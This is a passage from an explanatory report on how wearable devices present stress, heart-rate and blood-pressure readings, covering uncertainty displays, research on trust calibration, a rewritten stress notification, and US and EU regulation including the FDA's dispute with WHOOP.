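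A range shows uncertainty more directly than a single number. A resting heart rate shown as "59 to 65" discourages the wearer from reading much into a change of one beat. But two ranges can overlap even when the change between them is probably real, and many people comparing them by eye would conclude that nothing has changed. Suppose a watch shows 59 to 65 on Monday and 64 to 70 on Tuesday, so each reading has a margin of 3 beats. If the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the margin for the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 beats. The rise of 5 beats is larger than that, so it is probably real. A display meant for comparing days should therefore show the change and the margin for that change.

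Trends that average several nights reduce random error. If a single night's heart-rate reading is typically off by 6 beats per minute at random, the average of nine nights is typically off by only 2 (6 ÷ √9). Averaging doesn't remove an error that is the same every night. It also can't reveal a stressful half hour, and it is too slow for an irregular-rhythm alert.

The visual form of a display affects how accurately people read it. In *Exploring the Design Space of Glanceable Smartwatch Feedback Displays*, 202 people playing an online memory game occasionally saw a watch face for five seconds, then had to recall what share of a step goal it showed as complete. Pictures such as flowers and cartoon characters added about 4.5 percentage points of error compared with bars and circles. People were most accurate when progress appeared in increments of 5 to 10%, and much less accurate with increments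 of 20%. Showing progress in 1% increments didn't help.

A stress score with 100 levels is therefore probably more detailed than people can use at a glance, and more detailed than the evidence supports. It is not known whether using fewer levels would also change how much people trust a score.

### A display without a label

If labels are the problem, a device could show the signal and let the wearer interpret it. *Tensions of Data-Driven Reflection* (Howell, Devendorf and colleagues, 2018) describes a shirt with three grey stripes on the sleeve that turned white when the wearer's skin conductance rose suddenly. The researchers wanted people to question the display, so they made it small, slow and crude. Warm sunlight could also change the stripes, and hidden buttons let wearers switch the effect on or off. Seventeen people wore the shirt for 8 to 20 hours over two days.

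Some users used the display much as its designers had hoped. One woman's stripes changed while she and her husband were discussing a house move, and they ended up talking about how stressed she was and how he could support her. A man who was angry with his internet provider was struck by how physical his anger was.

Wearers rarely questioned whether the stripes on their shirts reflected their feelings, even when they disliked what the stripes seemed to mean. One woman's shirt stayed grey for most of an hour, and she recalled thinking, "Oh my God, I have no feelings". The sensor responds to excitement, not calm, so she had mistaken a calm person's normal signal for a defect in herself. Another woman felt left out because her husband's shirt kept changing, so she pressed the button to set off her own.

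Howell and colleagues suggest that the shirt's vague display may have added to its authority. A wearer can reject the word "stressed" as wrong, but a white stripe has no definite meaning, so the wearer supplies one and then takes the stripe as confirming it. The researchers wonder whether people would be more willing to disagree if they saw several conflicting interpretations together.

Participants may have kept their doubts to themselves out of politeness, and the researchers had told them beforehand that the signal is associated with excitement. No comparison group wore a labelled shirt. Still, removing the label isn't enough to make people sceptical. An open-ended display needs at least a plain statement of what the absence of a signal means.

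### Asking the wearer first

A watch can prompt wearers to report how they feel before it shows a reading. They can then compare the reading with a judgement it hasn't influenced. Ventura and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people over-relied on an AI's advice less often when they had to commit to their own answer before seeing the advice.

Committing to an answer may also make people less willing to change it. Everyone in the logic puzzle experiment answered before seeing the advice, and when the advice was right but hesitant, most people who had started out wrong kept their answer. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much of this was due to having already answered.

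Questions about context let wearers give the software explanations that its sensors can't supply, such as a fever, a large meal or an exciting match. Over time, the maker could also learn from the answers how often a "stressed" label matches how that person feels. If the software uses the answers to calculate the score, the wearer should know, because the score will then partly repeat what they entered.

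The students in the Leiden study received 340 surveys each, but they were taking part in research. Few customers would put up with that for long. The watch could show a question only when the signal is unusual, but wearers would soon learn that a question means their pulse is up and treat it as an alert. The maker would also never hear about stress that the sensor missed. Adding some questions at random times would help with both problems but would interrupt wearers more often.

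### How often these measures work

Wischnewski and colleagues describe the 96 papers' results for measures of this kind as mixed, and the papers differ too much in their tasks and measurements to give a meaningful overall success rate. In several, showing uncertainty, confidence or updated reliability improved trust calibration, but in another, showing the probability of each possible answer didn't help. Uncertainty displays increased workload in some studies, and in one they led to over-trust because the displays were unreliable.

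Explanations had equally mixed results. Some visual explanations helped, but in another experiment, explaining individual predictions made no difference. In one study, explanations helped users of an unreliable system but not users of a very reliable one.

Okamura and Yamada found that people who saw a cue only when they were relying on a system too much or too little did better than people who saw information about its performance all the time. This approach would be hard to copy on a watch, which usually can't detect whether its wearer has acted on a reading.

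Even without help calibrating their trust, people generally trust reliable systems more than unreliable ones, but some studies found that they trust the poor ones too much and the good ones too little. They also react strongly when reliability declines. In one experiment, people rated a system that had dropped from perfect to 80% reliability as less reliable than one that had been at 80% all along. People could likewise judge a watch that works flawlessly for a month and then misreads a few runs more harshly than one that was equally unreliable from the start.

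The research conditions differed greatly from ordinary wearable use. The papers report 61 laboratory studies, 40 online studies and no field studies. Common tasks included screening luggage, supervising automated vehicles and planning military missions. Only two papers concerned medicine, and wearables don't appear in the review's list of tasks. The reviewers noticed that many of the health papers they excluded tried to raise trust regardless of how good the system was.

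In one reviewed paper, researchers gave people a false figure for a system's reliability, but people soon disregarded it because they could see how the system performed. A false confidence level shown beside a stress score might mislead wearers for longer, since they rarely learn whether the score was right. The review's search ended in November 2022, and later work may have filled some of these gaps.

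### One notification, rewritten

Suppose a woman has been at her desk for 20 minutes when her watch vibrates and shows this:

> You're stressed! Stress level: 82. Take a minute to breathe.

The first change, before any rewording, is for the watch to send nothing if the light signal was poor or the wearer was moving. It should mark the gap in the wearer's record as "no reading", because someone could mistake an unlabelled gap for a calm period.

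Next, the label gives way to what the sensor detected:

> Your heart rate is higher than usual while you are still.

This wording is accurate only if a raised heart rate triggers the message. A score like Garmin's relies on heart rate variability and can be high when the heart rate is normal, so a maker using such a score would have to describe heart rate variability instead.

"Higher than usual" is still vague, so the third version adds the period and her own normal range. It also drops the 82, which looks precise but gives her nothing to compare it with:

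> Your heart rate has been about 84 for the past 20 minutes while you were still. Your usual range when sitting is 64 to 74.

She may now wonder what is wrong. The fourth version adds the main limit of the reading, on the first screen, where she will see it without pressing anything:

> Stress can cause this. So can excitement, a recent meal or an illness.

The instruction "Take a minute to breathe" becomes an optional button, because the watch has no data on whether the wearer is in a meeting or enjoying herself. A second button, "How was this calculated?", opens a sentence about the sensor, then a graph with the gaps marked, and then the results of accuracy tests on people sitting still.

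On some days, the watch could ask the wearer "How do you feel right now?" before showing her the message, and let her skip the question. It would also ask this at random times when her heart rate is normal, so that she can't infer the reading from the question alone.

The finished notification is longer than the original and harder to read at a glance, so the watch could show the heart rate and her usual range first, with the possible causes below. She may also like the new version less, since she perhaps bought the watch to find out whether she is stressed, and people in the puzzle experiment found confident advice more useful than hesitant advice. Only a test with real wearers could show whether the new version leads them to accept fewer wrong readings without rejecting more of the right ones.

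## What makers may claim and what they must show

In the United States, a company can sell a watch that scores stress from 0 to 100 without showing anyone that the score tracks stress. If the watch also alerts people to possible atrial fibrillation, the company first needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Regulators in the US and Europe judge each function by its intended use, which they infer from the maker's claims, instructions and design. One watch can therefore contain both a medical device and a reading that no regulator has examined.

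Scheid, Reed and West (2023), in *Is Wearable Fitness Technology a Medically Approved Device?*, give the example of the Apple Watch Series 7, whose ECG function is a medical device but whose blood oxygen reading is not. Apple warns in its manual against using the blood oxygen reading even for "consultation with a doctor", and Fitbit attaches a similar warning to its resting heart rate. Medical and wellness readings often appear in the same app, and Scheid and colleagues doubt that the average user can tell them apart.

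A wearer who learns that the FDA has reviewed a watch's ECG may trust the watch's stress score more. The review is a better reason for trust than a high price or a medical look, but only for the ECG. The stress score uses different software and has a much weaker reference standard.

### The FDA's wellness policy

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software from the definition of a medical device if the software encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued in January, also covers hardware. The agency doesn't intend to examine products that make only wellness claims and pose a low risk to safety.

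Managing stress counts as a wellness claim, but treating an anxiety disorder doesn't. A company may still say that tracking sleep and exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety".

The new version extends the policy to optical sensors that estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen, blood glucose or heart rate variability. The maker can't present these estimates as a substitute for an authorised device or use them to guide treatment. If the values resemble those that doctors use, the maker must have validated them, for example through its own tests. The guidance doesn't set a maximum error or require the maker to publish the results.

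A blood pressure of 128 over 82 needs validation because it looks like a clinical value, but a stress score of 64 probably doesn't, because it doesn't correspond to anything a doctor measures. The requirements can therefore be looser for the reading with the weaker scientific basis. The FDA states that including a product under the policy doesn't establish that it is safe or effective, but customers are unlikely to see that statement.

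Wellness products may also suggest that seeing a health professional could help when a reading is outside the usual range. The message can't name a disease or call the reading abnormal. This limit prevents unreviewed diagnoses, but an anxious wearer may find a vague warning more worrying than a specific one.

### What clearance requires and what it leaves open

A function with a medical purpose usually needs 510(k) clearance. The maker must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, meaning that it has the same intended use and that any technical differences don't make it less safe or effective. The riskiest devices instead need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

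Scheid and colleagues write that regulators accept medical features only after well-designed human studies. Large studies tested the rhythm alerts, but many 510(k) submissions contain no clinical trial.

Clearance also covers only the stated use. Apple says its ECG app and irregular-rhythm alert aren't for people under 22, and that the alert isn't designed for anyone already diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. All 172 patients in Rosman and colleagues' study had that diagnosis, so any who relied on Apple's alert were using it outside its intended purpose.

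Tudor and colleagues distinguish three stages of validation. The first shows that a device measures a signal accurately, the second that the measurement is related to health, and the third that acting on it improves health. A device can get clearance without reaching the third stage. Atrial fibrillation detection has progressed furthest, while blood pressure estimation without a cuff is still mostly at the first stage.

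### The WHOOP dispute

WHOOP sells a fitness band without a screen. In 2025 it introduced Blood Pressure Insights, which estimates members' blood pressure each morning. A member first calibrates it with an ordinary cuff. The software then makes its estimates from heart rate, heart rate variability and blood flow patterns recorded during sleep.

WHOOP had not sought FDA clearance for its blood pressure feature. In its *Warning Letter* (2025), sent in July, the FDA argued that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the company says it is for. The agency had cleared similar products whose labels didn't mention diagnosis. It also objected to WHOOP's phrase "medical-grade" and to a green, yellow and orange gauge that indicated a target range. The agency believed disclaimers couldn't outweigh the design, and some people were already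 using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

The FDA also argued that a wrong estimate could do serious harm. Someone with high blood pressure might see a falsely low value and feel reassured. If a doctor then measured a high value, patient and doctor might both blame it on nervousness at the clinic. Treatment could come late or not at all, which would raise the risk of a stroke or heart attack.

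WHOOP replied that the feature shows how the body responds to training, poor sleep and stress, and doesn't diagnose anything. It compared blood pressure with heart rate variability and breathing rate, which companies already offer without clearance. WHOOP cited the Cures Act and its own disclaimers in *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature*. It also told its online community that every member had to acknowledge that the feature wasn't a medical device.

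Karow's *WHOOP, There It Is* finds weaknesses on both sides. If an association with diagnosis were enough to make a product a medical device, bathroom scales would qualify, because doctors use weight to diagnose obesity. Many fitness products also use coloured zones. But WHOOP sold the feature in its most expensive membership tier, alongside functions that the FDA had cleared. Karow argues that this gave the feature medical credibility while the company denied that it was medical. Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reports that the band was called the WHOOP MG, short for "medical grade".

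The FDA's argument about harm is more persuasive than its argument about association. High blood pressure often causes no symptoms, so a wearer can't tell from how they feel that a reading is falsely low.

WHOOP also said that it had validated the feature against clinical readings and that the FDA hadn't questioned its accuracy. The second point is weak evidence of accuracy, because the company hadn't submitted the feature for review. In defending the feature, WHOOP says it trained the model on more than 32,000 nights of sleep from over 11,000 members, about three nights each, but it gives no error figure. It also mentions the clearance of its ECG, which has no bearing on the accuracy of its blood pressure estimates.

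WHOOP kept the feature available, and the January 2026 guidance then changed the policy in its favour. In one of the guidance's examples, a wrist-worn product that reports blood pressure, sleep and pulse can count as a wellness product if the maker has validated the blood pressure values and makes no medical claims.

In June, the FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026) ended the dispute. The agency said it didn't intend to enforce medical-device requirements, citing the new guidance and WHOOP's changes to the product and its labelling. The decision applies only to the feature "as modified". WHOOP's chief executive, Will Ahmed, credited the company's belief in "the strength of science", according to SGB Media's *Whoop gets a win for BPI feature*.

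The letter, however, contains no finding about accuracy and doesn't list the changes. In January, Karow could identify only the removal of "medical" and "clinical grade" claims. For cuffless devices in general, Tudor and colleagues report average differences of 2 to 8 mmHg in systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers, and say the devices don't meet recognised accuracy standards. Changing a company's wording doesn't remove the risk of false reassurance that the FDA described in 2025.

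### A promise and its disclaimer

WHOOP also promoted the blood pressure feature as a way to deal with stress. The company defends the feature by saying it was built to help members "Stay ahead of stress, dehydration, and fatigue" and make "more confident decisions". In its disclaimers, WHOOP says the feature isn't for medical decisions and can't replace a clinical monitor.

These statements don't contradict each other, but the disclaimers don't address the advertised benefit. A member who wants to know whether a high morning reading is a sign of stress learns only that it isn't a diagnosis. WHOOP gives a more useful qualification in another article, which the FDA quotes, acknowledging that there is little research on how blood pressure affects sleep, recovery and performance, and that the effects are poorly understood. That statement should appear beside the advertised benefit because it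 would give members a reason to be less confident in decisions based on the reading.

Garmin's wording has a similar gap, because the company calls the stress score a measurement in its manual but puts the caveats on a separate support page. A wearer wouldn't learn from a warning against medical use that a high score may have little to do with how stressed they feel.

### European rules on medical devices and emotion

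Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or predicting disease. The label, instructions and advertising all count as evidence of that intention. An atrial fibrillation alert is therefore a medical device. Software for lifestyle and well-being falls outside the definition, which usually excludes a general stress score.

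An independent organisation called a notified body has to assess most medical software before the maker can put the CE mark on it. Ordinary electronics also carry the CE mark under other laws, so the mark on a watch doesn't show that anyone has assessed its health readings.

The EU's 2024 AI Act can apply even if the maker claims no medical purpose. It covers AI systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes bodily signals. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would class a smartwatch as high-risk if it uses heart rate or voice to infer whether its wearer is sad, bored or happy, even if only the wearer sees the result. The Commission also expresses serious concerns about the scientific basis of such systems.

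Pain and fatigue are physical states under the Act, so detecting a tired driver isn't emotion recognition. Stress is harder to classify. The Act's examples of emotions don't include it, but the European Commission says the list isn't complete and wants a broad reading. A maker might argue that its score describes only a physiological state, though calling the result "stress" makes that argument harder. A fixed formula written by people may also fall outside the Act's definition of AI. Two watches with the same stress label could then face different rules if only one uses a trained model.

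The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, changed some of the Act's deadlines. The main dates are now:

| Situation | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Other professional use of emotion recognition | The organisation using it must tell the people exposed to it | 2 August 2026 |
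| Emotion recognition outside the banned settings | The maker must meet the requirements for high-risk AI | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The maker must meet the requirements for high-risk AI | 2 August 2028 |

Before the EU AI Act was amended, its high-risk requirements for emotion recognition were due to apply from August 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amendment didn't postpone the existing bans or the duty to inform people about emotion recognition (Steptoe, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*). The Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems are non-binding, and it planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026 (EU AI Regulation Decoded, *Draft high risk guidelines*, 2026).

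The workplace ban matters for wearables because companies already sell products that they say can track workers' emotions and stress from bodily signals, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* describes. The medical and safety exception is narrow. The Commission said in its 2025 guidelines on banned practices that the exception doesn't cover general monitoring of stress levels at work, so an employer can't avoid the ban just by calling such monitoring a wellness programme.

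The duty to inform falls on "deployers", the organisations or people that use a system under their own authority. The European Commission (2026) says this excludes individuals using AI for purely personal purposes. A gym that uses wristbands to infer its customers' moods would have to tell them, but people who use their own watches have no such duty. It's less clear when running the service for its customers makes a watchmaker a deployer. *EU AI Act Update*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, gives a wearable that infers mood as an example of a system covered by the duty, and puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The duty doesn't apply to uses that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes, subject to safeguards.

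The required notice must state that emotion recognition is operating, but it need not state how well the recognition works. The European Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* says these transparency duties will help people calibrate their trust in AI. A notice without an error rate can't help much with that, and in the fertility app experiment, mentioning AI raised people's expectations.

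The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems should be more useful. Articles 13 and 15 require instructions that state a system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. But these instructions are for deployers, so the Act doesn't guarantee that someone who buys a watch for personal use will see the figures.

### A minimum public record

A maker could publish a short record for every reading, whether or not the law treats it as medical. The table shows what the record might contain for heart rate and stress.

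| Entry | Heart rate | Stress score |
|---|---|---|
| What it is meant to measure | Heartbeats per minute | Either felt stress or bodily activation |
| Reference standard | ECG | Wearers' reports for felt stress, or a named physiological measure for activation |
| People tested | Number, age, sex, skin tone, body size and heart conditions | The same, plus whether testing took place in daily life |
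| Error by context | Average error and share of readings more than 10 beats off, at rest and in different activities | Share of "high stress" labels that match the reference, at work, at home and after meals |
| Readings withheld | Share in each group and activity | Share in each group and activity |
| Software | Version tested and effect of the latest update | Version tested and effect of the latest update |

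To fill in the first entry, a maker would have to choose between two meanings of "stress", and that choice would determine the second entry. For a readiness score, the maker would currently have to enter "none" under reference standard. Large errors need their own figure because an average can hide them, as the studies of skin tone showed. Tudor and colleagues also call for accuracy figures by demographic group.

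Makers need to report software updates because an update can change a reading when the wearer's body hasn't changed. Suppose an update makes a watch better at ignoring movement, and a wearer's resting heart rate reading drops from 62 to 58 overnight. The wearer might think a training plan is working. The maker could run the old and new software on the same stored recordings, publish the average difference and mark the date of the update on the wearer's graph. If an update changes what the score means or changes the readings a lot, the maker would need to repeat the tests on people.

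Regulators already pay attention to changes made to a product after its release. The FDA's decision on WHOOP doesn't cover later modifications, and under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), AI supplied as a software update can itself be high-risk.

### Delay, cost and trade secrets

Medical clearance can be slow. WHOOP describes getting its ECG feature cleared as a "multi-year effort", and a similar wait for every sleep or stress feature would delay useful improvements. A public record needn't cause that delay, because the maker could release a feature marked "not yet tested" and add results later. This would suit a stress score much better than a blood pressure estimate, because an inaccurate estimate could lead someone to miss treatment.

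Testing would be harder for a small company to afford than for Apple. The cost should be manageable for heart rate. University researchers in Thailand tested four watches on 40 people, though a maker would need a larger and more varied group to report errors for each kind of wearer. Felt stress is harder to test well. The Leiden study followed hundreds of students for 85 days. A maker that can't afford such a study could still sell the stress score, but it would have to leave the accuracy entry blank. A company that has already validated a feature, as WHOOP says it has, could publish the error at little extra cost.

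Makers also have a legitimate interest in protecting their algorithms. The record would describe what goes into a test and what comes out, so makers wouldn't have to publish the formula or the model. Competitors would learn where a product performs badly, but they can already buy one and test it themselves. Outside tests would still be necessary, because researchers couldn't reproduce a secret calculation and a maker's own tests might favour easy conditions.

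American makers might also hesitate to publish test results because they fear losing a product's wellness status. The FDA requires validation for wellness values that resemble clinical ones, but a product loses its wellness status if its labelling or advertising claims "clinical accuracy". A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against publishing a comparison with a hospital monitor, even an unflattering one. The FDA could remove that doubt by stating that publishing test results, including the errors, does not count as a medical claim.
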